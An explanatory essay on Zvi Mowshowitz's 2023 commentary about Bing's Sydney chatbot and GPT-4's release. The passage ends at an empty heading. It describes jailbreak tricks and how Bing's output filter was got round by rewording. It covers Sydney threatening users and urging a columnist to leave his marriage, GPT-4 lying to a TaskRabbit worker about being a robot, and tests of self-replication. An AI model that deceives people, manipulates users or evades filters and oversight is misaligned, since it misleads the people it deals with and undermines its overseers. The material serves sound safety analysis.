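# Zvi Mowshowitz on Bing's Sydney chatbot and the launch of GPT-4, February–March 2023

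## The Bing chatbot, GPT-4 and Mowshowitz's posts about them

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It ran on a language model from OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT a little over two months earlier. Users soon called the chatbot Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it. Some got hostile or unhinged replies and posted them online. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote long posts about both releases as they happened, arguing that the companies were putting out systems they neither understood nor could reliably control.

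Mowshowitz writes the blog *Don't Worry About the Vase*. He publishes it mainly on Substack, as he told new subscribers in *The Best of Don't Worry About the Vase* (2023), and posts full copies on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. Before 2023 he had written many long posts on COVID-19 and a few on AI, including one about the tricks users played on ChatGPT on the day of its release. One reader of his first weekly AI post, *AI #1: Sydney and Bing* (2023), remembered the pandemic series and thought that an epidemiologist who gave up some precision for readability had changed more minds than Mowshowitz had. The reader thought the argument about AI needed somebody like her.

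### The events and the posts

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a wider audience on 7 February, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023). People joined a waiting list and got access over the following days. By 9 February, someone had revealed the chatbot's code name, Sydney, by getting it to print the instructions that Microsoft placed ahead of each conversation. Willison copied some of these instructions to his blog that day, including one not to disclose the name.

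Marvin von Hagen had tweeted the chatbot's rules, and on 14 February he posted replies in which it called him a threat. The technology newsletter Stratechery reproduced his tweet. The next day Willison collected the strangest cases in *Bing: "I will not harm you unless you harm me first"* (2023), which had more than a million visitors by 24 February.

On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five messages per chat and fifty per day. Mowshowitz expected the five-message limit to prevent the strangest exchanges but also to hamper anyone doing real research, who would lose the conversation's context at every restart. Microsoft soon raised the caps to six per chat and sixty per day, and promised to raise the daily cap to a hundred.

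OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. According to the announcement, which Willison quoted that day, the model accepted images as well as text, and OpenAI had spent six months aligning it. Aligning a system means getting it to pursue what its developers or users intend. On 23 March, OpenAI announced *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), which let the chatbot fetch current information, run computations and use other companies' services.

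Mowshowitz's posts run alongside these events:

- **21 February:** *AI #1: Sydney and Bing*. The best-known Bing conversations, Microsoft's restrictions, theories of what had gone wrong, and a numbered statement of his views on extinction risk.
- **2 March:** *AI #2*. The loosened caps, reports of earlier tests of Sydney, and OpenAI's statement of its plans for more advanced AI.
- **9 March:** *AI #3*. A new explanation of Sydney's hostility.
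- **21 March:** *AI #4: Introducing GPT-4*. The launch announcement, and then four sections on OpenAI's system card, its published account of the model's risks, tests and safeguards.
- **27 March:** *GPT-4 Plugs In*. A short separate post on the plugins.
- **30 March:** *AI #5: Level One Bard*. A general roundup of the week's AI news, with one section on Google's rival chatbot, Bard, and another on a few late evaluations of GPT-4.

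In *AI #3*, Mowshowitz discussed a new explanation of Sydney's behaviour from a LessWrong post by Cleo Nardo. Nardo argued that training a model to play a helpful character also makes the opposite character easy to bring out, and called this the Waluigi Effect. Mowshowitz thought it was by far the best account of Sydney's behaviour he had seen.

*AI #5* adds less, but it includes a good example of how fast AI was progressing. Three months earlier, the economist Bryan Caplan had bet that no AI would earn As on five of his last six exams by January 2029. ChatGPT had earned a D on his exam, but GPT-4 got an A. After looking at the exam, Mowshowitz was only mildly surprised, because an A took 60 points out of 100, the first 20 were for restating what two well-known economists had said, and many of the other questions probably resembled material in the training data. He also thought the distance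 from D to A was small, because a program that can pass at all already has most of the ability it needs to earn an A.

### Predicting text, and changing the predictions

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the end and runs again on the longer text. The probabilities come from training, in which the model predicts the next token at each point in an enormous body of writing. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody writes rules for what the model should say. A chatbot is the same program run on text laid out as a dialogue, with the program writing one side.

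Microsoft's instructions, the user's messages and any web pages Bing had fetched all reached the model as text to continue. The instructions made some continuations more likely than others but had no special authority. Mowshowitz explained that a developer cannot insert any text that the model will treat as certainly true, because the training data contains so many passages that falsely claim to be true. (His example was the film *Fargo*, which opens with a false claim that it is based on a true story.) An angry reply from Sydney was likewise, in the first place, a prediction that an angry reply came next.

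He also made the stronger claim that a model has to simulate whatever produces a text in order to predict it well. Only 25% of his followers agreed when he polled them, although many of the rest seem to have objected to the word "every" in his wording.

Developers have two main ways of changing a finished model's behaviour. One is fine-tuning, which is more training of the same kind on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as sample dialogues between a user and a polite assistant. Fine-tuning takes little computing. Mowshowitz reported that a model called Dolly, with 6 billion internal numbers compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, started following instructions after only three hours of it.

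Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is harder to get working. People rate the model's outputs, and developers typically train a second model to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model over many rounds to produce outputs that score well. Mowshowitz granted that RLHF is good at producing answers that raters like. He doubted that it does much for the model's inner workings, and he expected it to fail with a sufficiently intelligent system, which would learn to tell the raters what they wanted to hear.

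A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules. In one trick described in *AI #3*, the user writes the opening words of the forbidden answer. Because the model continues the text it is given, a refusal is then no longer likely. In another, the user asks for the answer in an odd style of language. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI could patch such tricks only one at a time.

A hallucination is a fluent statement with no basis in fact or in the model's sources. When Mowshowitz tried Google's Bard, it would make up a story about Donald Trump being a lizard person and invent newspaper articles to support it. Next-token prediction distinguishes real citations from plausible fake ones only in that the real ones are often more probable.

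### What he already believed

Mowshowitz had largely made up his mind about where AI was heading before Bing's chatbot appeared, and he was open about it. A list late in *AI #1* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term he extends to any AI able to transform the world. He thought AGI was possible and perhaps close, though he expected it later than did most of the people he knew who took the danger seriously.

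Mowshowitz's argument begins with two ideas that were already old in the field. The orthogonality thesis holds that an AGI design can have any final goal, so intelligence alone does not ensure good goals. Instrumental convergence holds that a capable system pursuing almost any goal will also try to keep itself running, stop people from changing its goal, and gain intelligence, resources and power. Mowshowitz combined these ideas to conclude that, by default, a sufficiently capable AGI would take what it needs and everybody would die. He thought this would follow from nearly any goal a developer might specify, even if the AGI had no malice.

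He added that there would be no second attempt after a serious failure. Engineers normally learn from failures, but people could not stop a system much smarter and faster than themselves once it was acting against them. Races make this worse, because each competing group has less time to solve the problem and there are more chances for one of them to get it wrong. He compared those who worry mainly about which company or country gets AGI first to monkeys squabbling over a poisoned banana.

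The weakest link, to my mind's-eye critic as to many real ones, is how rare safe systems are.

Mowshowitz wrote that a developer must hit a target of "measure zero" in the space of possible AGIs, meaning that a random draw has no chance of landing there, just as a rocket that nobody knows how to aim will miss the moon. But developers train systems towards a goal rather than drawing them at random, so a critic can accept everything he wrote about the space of possible systems and still expect training to get close enough. *AI #1* answers this objection, if at all, with his doubt about RLHF. He doubted it because training selects for what raters approve of, and a clever enough system can earn approval by fooling them.

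A search chatbot could not settle most of this because it was not an AGI, and Mowshowitz described the systems of the day as "Mostly Harmless". But two items on his list were relevant to what Microsoft and OpenAI were doing that spring. One was that nobody understands current language models, which he called "giant inscrutable matrices", or knows how to control them properly. The other was that companies in a race take less care.

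He did not claim to have proved any of it. He called himself an amateur "the same way I am one everywhere else", warned that writing quickly left little time for experts to correct him, and said he would sometimes state his views without explaining or defending them. He referred readers to other writers, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, for the full argument. The list is therefore best read as a set of premises, and readers who reject them can still ask whether he was right about Bing and GPT-4.

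### The form of the roundups

The first post began with the Bing conversations, then moved on to practical uses, jobs and other news before discussing human extinction. It then covered "bad takes", which were arguments about AI risk that Mowshowitz thought mistaken, and some thoughts on what to do. In *AI #3* he wrote that the structure was "getting settled", with current developments in sections 2 to 17, the danger to humanity in 18 to 25, and jokes in 26. *AI #5* has the same order over 31 sections.

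The order let readers who only wanted to know what the new tools could do stop halfway, and Mowshowitz encouraged skipping. It also separated two concerns that were both called "AI safety". He complained in *AI #1* that people usually used the term to mean preventing racist or otherwise offensive output, which he considered a real but different problem. He used a blunter label for the fear that AI would kill everyone, and by *AI #3* it had become "NotKillEveryoneism".

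Many of the headings took shape within these five weeks, as a comparison of the contents list of *AI #1* with that of *AI #5* makes plain:

| Subject | *AI #1* | *AI #5* |
|---|---|---|
| Practical uses | Mundane Utility | Language Models Offer Mundane Utility |
| Employment | They Took Our Jobs! | They Took Our Jobs |
| Bots and fakes | Botpocalypse Soon? | Deepfaketown and Botpocalypse Soon |
| Other news | In Other AI News This Week | In Other AI News |
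| Arguments he rejected | Bad Don't-Kill-Everyone-ism Takes Ho! | Bad NotKillEveryoneism Takes |
| Jokes | (no section) | The Lighter Side |

The series continued after the events that started it, reaching number 106 in March 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-4.5. That is almost exactly one roundup a week for two years. The 2025 roundups still had sections for mundane utility, lost jobs, deepfakes and the lighter side.

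## What users' conversations with Bing could show

Microsoft wanted a friendly search assistant. Three of the best-known conversations from February 2023 show how differently the chatbot behaved with some users, and how much those users did to elicit that behavior.

In one conversation Mowshowitz describes, a user did little more than ask where the new *Avatar* film was showing nearby. The chatbot insisted that the year was 2022, suggested that the user's phone might have a virus, and added, "You have not been a good user." The model's training data ran only up to 2021, according to The Verge (2023), so it had to guess the year unless it looked up the date. The scolding is stranger, but once the chatbot had contradicted the user a few times, it was continuing the text of a quarrel, and quarrels tend to get worse.

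Marvin von Hagen had given the chatbot more material to respond to, because he had tweeted its rules and Bing could find them by searching the web. The chatbot called him a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality", asked him not to hack it again, and told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you." Many computers in fiction talk this way to people who tamper with them.

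Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, worked hardest. He talked with the chatbot for two hours and published the whole transcript, which went roughly like this:

1. Roose asks about its name, its rules and how it feels about them. The chatbot replies that it is not stressed but that inappropriate requests make it "feel sad and angry", as Fortune (2023) reported.
2. He introduces Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of the psyche that a person hides. After what Roose's column, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023), calls "prodding", the chatbot answers that if it had a shadow self, that self would be tired of its rules and want to be free, powerful and alive.
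3. He asks what destructive acts would satisfy this self. A list appears that includes hacking and propaganda. Then it vanishes, and a stock apology takes its place.
4. He asks again, stressing that the acts are hypothetical and that the answer need not break any rules. This time he gets a list that stays: deleting Bing's data, bullying and scamming people from fake accounts, manipulating users into doing illegal things. He pushes further and gets to murder and stolen nuclear codes, and that answer vanishes too.
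5. The chatbot calls him pushy and manipulative and asks to end the conversation. Roose goes back to easy, friendly questions until it is chatting normally again.
6. He asks for the names of junior employees on the project. The chatbot praises Alice Smith, Bob Jones and Carol Lee.
7. He assures it that they are friends and asks for a secret it has never told anyone. After some stalling, it declares its love for him. He says he is married. It replies that he is not happy in his marriage, and keeps coming back to the subject until he stops.

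Mowshowitz thought Roose had questioned the chatbot exactly as reporters question people, by winning the source's trust, backing off when the source bristles, asking for a hypothetical and offering friendship. He thought the shadow-self speech was a very good answer to Roose's question. Mollman (2023) reported that Roose admitted to pushing the system out of its comfort zone. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said that the more a user teases the chatbot down such a path, "the further and further it gets away from grounded reality". An entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, compares the exchange to improvised theatre, where each actor accepts the other's premise and adds to it.

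The comparison with a human source fits Roose's technique better than it fits the chatbot's answers. A person who gives in to such questioning reveals something that was already true, but the chatbot gave him Alice, Bob and Carol, the stock names in textbook examples. Improvisation is also a better explanation for how the love scene began than for why it continued after Roose objected.

All three conversations became famous because they were strange. Users posted the replies that shocked them, and Mowshowitz chose his examples from those posts. Some of his other examples came from users who were trying to provoke the chatbot. One man it called a liar had falsely claimed to have superpowers. Mowshowitz had no count of ordinary chats for comparison, so readers couldn't tell from his post how often the chatbot insulted someone who just wanted a recipe. The closest figure in the post was for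 accuracy, where 7 of 15 answers to questions about recent news contained errors.

Even a few cases are enough to show that Microsoft did not have its chatbot under control. The *Avatar* chat is the best example because the user only wanted to see a film.

### The dispute over "misaligned"

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, collected these and other conversations on LessWrong and called the chatbot blatantly and aggressively misaligned. He had a good case in the plain sense of the word, because Microsoft intended a helpful assistant and the chatbot threatened users.

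John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that the label was probably a mistake. He argued that a model can print "I'm thinking about ways to kill you" without any computation inside it representing the user or ways to kill them, just as it can describe a newspaper article that doesn't exist. He also argued that a model's talk of "my rules" doesn't show that it has rules. He would call a reply misaligned if it caused real harm, for instance by driving someone to suicide, or if the model had optimised it to cause such harm, even if it failed. Most of Hubinger's examples seemed to him to be dramatic shows of misalignment that did little damage.

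Newer evidence supports him on the gap between what models say and what they do. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about a charter for choosing which trading ship to send on a voyage. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers replaced just 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit, the figure fell to 13%. Yet in ordinary chat the two versions endorsed the charter about equally. The model's statements about its principles were close to useless for predicting its choices. (This is no comfort to a developer. If threats are poor evidence of bad intentions, good manners are poor evidence of good ones.)

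The end of Roose's transcript is a harder case for Wentworth's test. The chatbot pressed a married man to give up on his marriage. A model might write this if it had optimised its reply to break up the marriage, or if it was merely continuing a melodrama, and nobody can tell which from the transcript alone. Much of the disagreement is about whether "misaligned" describes a product's behaviour or an aim inside the model.

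Mowshowitz quoted Wentworth at length and was similarly wary of reading feelings into the text. He wrote that if you ask a next-token predictor how it feels, you should not take the answer too seriously. Branwen, whose theory of Sydney comes next, had cited research in which larger models more often expressed a desire for resources or self-preservation. Mowshowitz pointed out that expressing such a desire is very different from acting on it, or from wanting anything at all. But he agreed that tormenting something for fun when it behaves like a distressed human still felt "pretty sociopathic".

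Even so, he saw the episode as support for his general claim that nobody understands these models or can properly control them. The two views are consistent on control, because a system that wants nothing can still fail to behave as Microsoft intended. The vanishing lists in Roose's chat are good evidence of this. Microsoft evidently had a filter for such material, but the filter acted only after the text was on the screen, and Roose got much of the same material past it by rewording his question.

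Mowshowitz sketched how a search engine without goals might gain power over people. In his story, users notice that it treats its admirers better, so they flatter it in public and become afraid to criticise it, and eventually a movement forms around it. He thought this very unlikely, but told the story to show how much next-token prediction could do if humans supplied what it lacked.

Mowshowitz's claim about understanding is shakier. He went through Roose's transcript and explained nearly every reply as what the prompt had called for. That is a useful kind of understanding, although he did this afterwards and was explaining the text rather than the computation that produced it. He also thought that better testing would have caught far more of the problem before launch. That view and the theory he favoured about what had gone wrong both suggest haste more than a lack of understanding.

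### Branwen's explanation

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who follows language models closely, suggested in a comment on Hubinger's post that Sydney was an early GPT-4. In his account, Microsoft had fine-tuned it in a hurry on sample dialogues, skipped RLHF (the training on human ratings that ChatGPT had received), and connected it to live search results. Mowshowitz reprinted the comment and put "the bulk of the probability" on this theory.

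Part of Branwen's argument was that Microsoft had had little time. It had had only the short gap since ChatGPT's release, or perhaps six months, because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had seen the new model the previous summer. But OpenAI and DeepMind had worked on learning from human preferences for more than six years. Branwen also doubted that OpenAI would share its rating data and RLHF code, and thought it might have given Microsoft little more than the raw model. Branwen argued that an engineer in that position, with a hard deadline, would choose fine-tuning because it is so much simpler.

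The chatbot's habits also suggested how it had been trained. Raw GPT models tend to get stuck repeating themselves, and so did Sydney. Mowshowitz noticed sentences repeating a theme with variations throughout Roose's transcript. ChatGPT doesn't get stuck this way, presumably because human raters penalize repetition. Sydney also fixated on 2022 and on the name Sydney. If these fixations had come only from the instructions at the top of each chat, Microsoft could have edited them out, so Branwen guessed that fine-tuning had built them into the model itself.

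Sydney also got worse as a conversation went on. A model that has only imitated good dialogues has learned little about recovering from bad ones. Because it builds on its own earlier replies, one strange reply makes another more likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each turn has a 2% chance of making the model's behavior permanently strange. The chance that it still behaves normally after *n* turns is then 0.98ⁿ, or about 90% after 5 turns and 36% after 50. RLHF can teach a model to recover because people rate its own output, including its mistakes. On this theory, Microsoft's cap on chat length was a crude way to end conversations before errors accumulated.

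Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected instead that Microsoft had removed the guardrails that filtered ChatGPT's toxic output. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had done a decent job with that filtering and that he found the decision to remove it bizarre. Users would see much the same replies if Microsoft had never had a safeguard, although that would be a different mistake. Mowshowitz, who had also read a thread of Narayanan's on possible causes, considered the defence that such failures are impossible to find in a lab. He granted that no hired team can match the whole internet, but thought Microsoft could have tested much better. Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing at Microsoft, called this line of attack a genuine surprise, because his colleagues had been concentrating on accuracy, security and the usual worries about responsible AI.

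On 14 March Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running on GPT-4, so Branwen was right about the model. He was probably also right that it was an early version. According to The Verge, OpenAI shared its new model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. That was before most of OpenAI's six months of work on aligning GPT-4.

It is still unclear whether Microsoft skipped RLHF. When its staff described the chatbot's training at the launch, Branwen understood them to mean only learning from examples, plus a classifier to catch obvious problems such as violence. Such a classifier would explain the vanishing lists. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft that the model needed more training to reduce bizarre answers.

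A December 2023 New Yorker article by Charles Duhigg, based largely on Microsoft's account, counts against Branwen's theory about the training. It describes hundreds of workers comparing pairs of answers from Microsoft's version of GPT-4, a method Duhigg calls RLHF. Branwen suspected that the staff were describing work they had done after Sydney, but allowed that they might have done it earlier, so badly that nobody noticed. Without dates for the work, his theory about the training is only plausible, though the part about the model has been confirmed.

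If Mowshowitz was right on both, the episode would support his case as a clear example of a company releasing a system it did not control. It would be much weaker evidence for his argument that nobody knew how to control one, because OpenAI had a method that worked tolerably well on ChatGPT and Microsoft did not use it. And if Sydney never had any RLHF, its behavior cannot support his prediction that RLHF would fail on far more intelligent systems.

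### Coverage of Bing in Bing's search results

Live search gave Bing a problem that ChatGPT did not have at the time. When a user asked about Sydney, Bing could fetch articles and tweets that quoted Sydney's wildest replies, and the model would then predict what a famously unhinged chatbot would say next. If the user posted the result, it could appear in someone else's search within hours. Branwen called this a positive feedback loop, and it needs no retraining. He also expected a slower loop, because later models would train on the coverage and Microsoft could not delete it from the internet.

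Coverage of Bing reached the model, including von Hagen's tweets. In another chat, the replies dismissed an article about Bing as a hoax. In a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, the replies included complaints about earlier news stories and eventually compared the reporter to Hitler. It is less clear that the coverage made the replies more hostile. Somebody would have had to run the same prompts without the coverage to find out.

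For the slower version, the *Bing Sydney AI* directory on Branwen's website lists a 2024 article by Roose about trying to improve his "tainted reputation" with chatbots. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence, from a controlled experiment. The researchers trained four language models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each and varied only the text about AI. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the documents. For the other two, they added synthetic articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions. The AI systems misbehaved in the texts added for one model and behaved well in those added for the other.

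Each model then answered 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions. The worse action was something like deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions and left out the other 1,503. The models chose the worse action this often:

| Training text | Situations the added documents covered | Other situations |
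|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The effect of filtering suggests that Branwen was right to worry about what people write about AI. However, adding stories of AI misbehaviour made surprisingly little difference, and none in situations the stories did not cover. After Tice and colleagues trained all four models further to act as assistants, the model trained on these extra stories chose the worse action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Stories of good behaviour had a far larger and lasting effect. With an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the worse action 9% of the time, against 34% for the one trained on ordinary text.

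The experiment used small models, with one training run for each kind of text, and picking between two written options is very different from holding a two-hour conversation. It also did not involve live search or a named character like Sydney. Still, the results make it hard to believe that a few hundred more articles about a rude chatbot would much change a model already trained on all the internet's stories about evil robots. Fine-tuning can also override the influence of such text, whether that influence is good or bad. In the ship-dispatching study by Baines and colleagues, those 164 examples outweighed documents totaling 190 million tokens.

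## What the tests run before GPT-4's release could show

Users found Sydney's faults after its release, whereas OpenAI spent months looking for GPT-4's faults before release and then published an account of them in the system card at the end of its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The card concentrates on two versions of the model. OpenAI had fine-tuned the early version to follow instructions, with few safeguards, and trained the launch version further to be helpful and harmless. The card's most alarming examples, such as suggestions for killing as many people as possible with one dollar, come from the early version.

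GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. That month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts as a red team, to look for harmful behaviour before others found it. More than 50 took part, from fields including chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and law. One of them connected GPT-4 to tools for searching papers and ordering chemicals, and got it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The same method could find alternatives to a dangerous compound. Mowshowitz credited this test to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), but OpenAI described it as the work of other testers. OpenAI acknowledged that it had picked the examples in GPT-4's system card to illustrate particular harms, so they don't show how common those harms were.

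The GPT-4 System Card reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. The fall is relative, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 50 of 100 such requests (a made-up number), GPT-4 would have answered 9. OpenAI got part of this improvement by using GPT-4 to grade its own answers during training. The grader followed a written rubric and sorted each answer into classes such as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, disallowed content or a safe reply. Training then rewarded refusals of harmful requests and replies to harmless ones. The early version of GPT-4 had refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes, while the launch version gave a list with a health warning. Mowshowitz liked that change, though he called his section on this training "Ensuring GPT-4 is No Fun".

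### Whether GPT-4 could copy itself

ARC, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether a program built around GPT-4, running on a rented server with a little money, could earn more, set up copies of itself and become harder to stop. The program ran the model in a simple loop, executing any code it wrote and feeding back the results. The model could also reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing a language model on a new server and hiding its traces. ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating and acquiring resources.

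One task became far better known than that result. In the card's short summary, GPT-4 messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and asks for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asks whether it is a robot, and GPT-4 replies that it has a vision impairment.

The transcript ARC Evals later published, *The TaskRabbit example*, is longer and less dramatic. According to the prompt, the model wanted an account with 2Captcha, a paid service that solves CAPTCHAs, but opening one required solving a CAPTCHA. Its task was to hire a human to do so. The model wrote an advertisement offering $20 and chose a worker, who opened the account. Logging in brought up another CAPTCHA, and the model proposed delegating it to a copy of itself, which could not see images either. The researcher replaced that proposal with a line pointing out that the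 worker could solve CAPTCHAs.

The model sent a screenshot, and the worker solved the puzzle. When the website produced another, the worker asked whether the model was a robot. The model wrote "I should not reveal that I am a robot" where the worker could not see it, and then sent its excuse. The worker solved this puzzle too and got five stars and a 10% tip, but by then the CAPTCHA had timed out. The researcher didn't want to bother the worker again and ended the run, so GPT-4 never got into the account.

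| Part of the episode | Who supplied it |
|---|---|
| The plan to use TaskRabbit and 2Captcha | The prompt |
| Accounts, a debit card with $250 and the fake name Mary Brown | The prompt |
| The advertisement, the price and the choice of worker | GPT-4 |
| Typing and clicking in the browser | A researcher, following GPT-4's commands |
| The idea of going back to the worker for the login | A researcher |
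| The excuse about eyesight | GPT-4 |

ARC Evals explained that it had allowed help with obstacles that seemed trivial to explore abilities just beyond the model's reach. That is a sensible way to anticipate what later models could do, but the system card didn't mention the help. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) treats the episode as a leading example of selective reporting in research on AI scheming. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) called a popular retelling "wildly misleading" and argued that poor eyesight is simply a statistically likely reason for a woman named Mary Brown to need help with a CAPTCHA.

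*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of the subject, acknowledges the hints but stresses that nobody had suggested lying. This is nearly right, since the model came up with the excuse itself, but the prompt had supplied a false name, which at least hinted at concealment. Even if Quanta Magazine's explanation of the excuse is correct, the worker was still deceived.

The episode is decent evidence that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie while carrying out a task people had set, but very poor evidence that it would seek power. Mowshowitz, working from the card, wrote that the tests had "no humans in the loop anywhere", which was wrong for this task. The human help also makes ARC's main finding more convincing, since the model did not finish the job even with a person doing the browsing and supplying a hint.

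### "Probably" incapable

Mowshowitz complained that ARC could not fine-tune the model, although he was sure somebody would eventually fine-tune GPT-4 to seek power. He also complained that ARC never tested the final version, which had a longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the final version before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

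ARC's team followed up with a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), which measured whether models could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new difficulties. The launch version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early one, so OpenAI had released a more capable model than the one ARC first tested, as Mowshowitz feared. Still, a casual user without access to fine-tuning was very unlikely to get the launch version close to replicating on its own.

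Mowshowitz objected most angrily to the word "probably" in OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself. He compared this to saying that an experiment probably won't ignite the atmosphere. Until a developer can turn "probably" into "definitely", he wrote, "You. Don't. Deploy. That." He added that by "definitely" he did not mean a probability of exactly zero, and that he would accept "almost certainly".

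Some invented numbers show why the word "probably" might matter. If "probably not" means a 5% chance that the model can replicate, and releasing a model that can replicate has a 1% chance of leading to everyone's death, then the expected number of deaths in a world of about 8 billion people is 5% × 1% × 8 billion, or 4 million. If testing brings the 5% down to 0.01%, the expected number is 8,000.

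The same arithmetic shows a weakness in his rule. If *q* were really 1%, "almost certainly" would not be good enough either, because an expected toll of 8,000 is still dreadful. And a program that can copy itself may be far from able to kill everyone. If *q* is one in a million, a 5% chance of replication gives an expected toll of 400. Most of the disagreement is about *q*, which ARC's test was not designed to measure.

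### A trial run

Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, wrote in a comment Mowshowitz quoted that the tests did not yet provide convincing evidence about dangerous capabilities, and that fine-tuning might be the most important missing piece. He considered the tests practice at running evaluations and building the institutions to do so. Beth Barnes, who led the evaluation team, also described them as a trial run. Mowshowitz thought this was exactly right, and he was very pleased that OpenAI had commissioned the tests before they were clearly necessary.

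This is hard to reconcile with "You. Don't. Deploy. That." If the rule applied to GPT-4, OpenAI broke it. But Mowshowitz then wrote that the release "definitely wasn't that moment" when safety tests had to work, and was "the first serious rehearsal". He was evidently more confident than OpenAI that GPT-4 was harmless, and he cannot have got that confidence from a test he thought inadequate.

The rule makes more sense as a standard for later models, one that developers should start practising early. On that reading, his complaint about GPT-4 itself is fairly modest. It is that OpenAI gave a weaker assurance than it should have been able to give, and improved the model after the outside testers had finished.

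ARC's team expected labs to contain a model once it had shown that it could replicate. John Wentworth, who had disputed the word "misaligned" for Sydney, replied that by then it might be too late, because developers often give models some internet access during training and users find ways to get more out of a model after release. He wanted developers to hold back a model that was "almost but not quite" able to replicate in a test. Mowshowitz agreed, and added that if a model comes anywhere close, even training the next one is highly dangerous.

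Stopping short of a line requires some idea of how far away it is, and here OpenAI had done something that Mowshowitz admired. It had chosen training methods whose results it could predict from much smaller models. OpenAI fitted the equation

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and *C* is the amount of computing used to train it. The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as computing grows, while *c* is the loss that no amount of computing would remove. The fitted curve predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve most of a set of programming problems, though the model did worse than expected on the easiest group.

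Mowshowitz took this to mean that OpenAI had given up some capability to know what it was going to get, which he called "an important kind of real safety". OpenAI's stated reason was more practical, that tuning a very large model by trial and error is not feasible. He also noticed that the method for predicting performance on programming problems works only where smaller models sometimes succeed, and OpenAI left the 15 hardest problems out of its predictions. If every small model fails at replicating itself, there is no curve to extend, and the first success could come as a surprise.

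### Calibration before and after RLHF

GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's factual tests. But OpenAI warned that a more truthful model can be more dangerous when it makes things up, because users have stopped checking its answers. With a reliable measure of the model's confidence, users would know when to check. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability should be correct.

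OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Before RLHF, the model was very well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.007, or 0.7 percentage points. After RLHF, the error was 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points.

Mowshowitz thought the second graph looked like human error, with probabilities bunched into vague categories such as "highly unlikely" and "probably". He suggested using the pre-RLHF model to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct, and colouring the text to show the estimates. He also predicted that RLHF would strengthen other human biases, such as scope insensitivity (caring roughly as much about a few victims as about many), the sunk cost fallacy, and judging a story more probable when someone adds plausible details.

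There is a simpler explanation for the loss of calibration, which does not involve human raters' biases at all. Suppose that for some type of question answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model gives A a probability *q*, the average penalty in ordinary next-token training is

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*),

which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. That training therefore rewards an honest probability. Now suppose that raters give one point for each right answer and none for a wrong one. The average score is 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*, which is highest at *q* = 1. The best policy is to answer A every time, and the probability stops being a forecast. This is a simplified picture of RLHF, but it would produce badly calibrated probabilities even if every rater were perfectly rational.

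If that is most of what happened, the calibration result gives little reason to expect the other biases. The same report also shows that RLHF made the model less likely to repeat some popular mistakes. On TruthfulQA, a test full of appealing falsehoods, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 before RLHF and much better afterwards. Calibration results alone can't replace the experiment Mowshowitz rightly had in mind, giving the classic bias questions to the same model before and after RLHF.

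### Jailbreaks and stronger models

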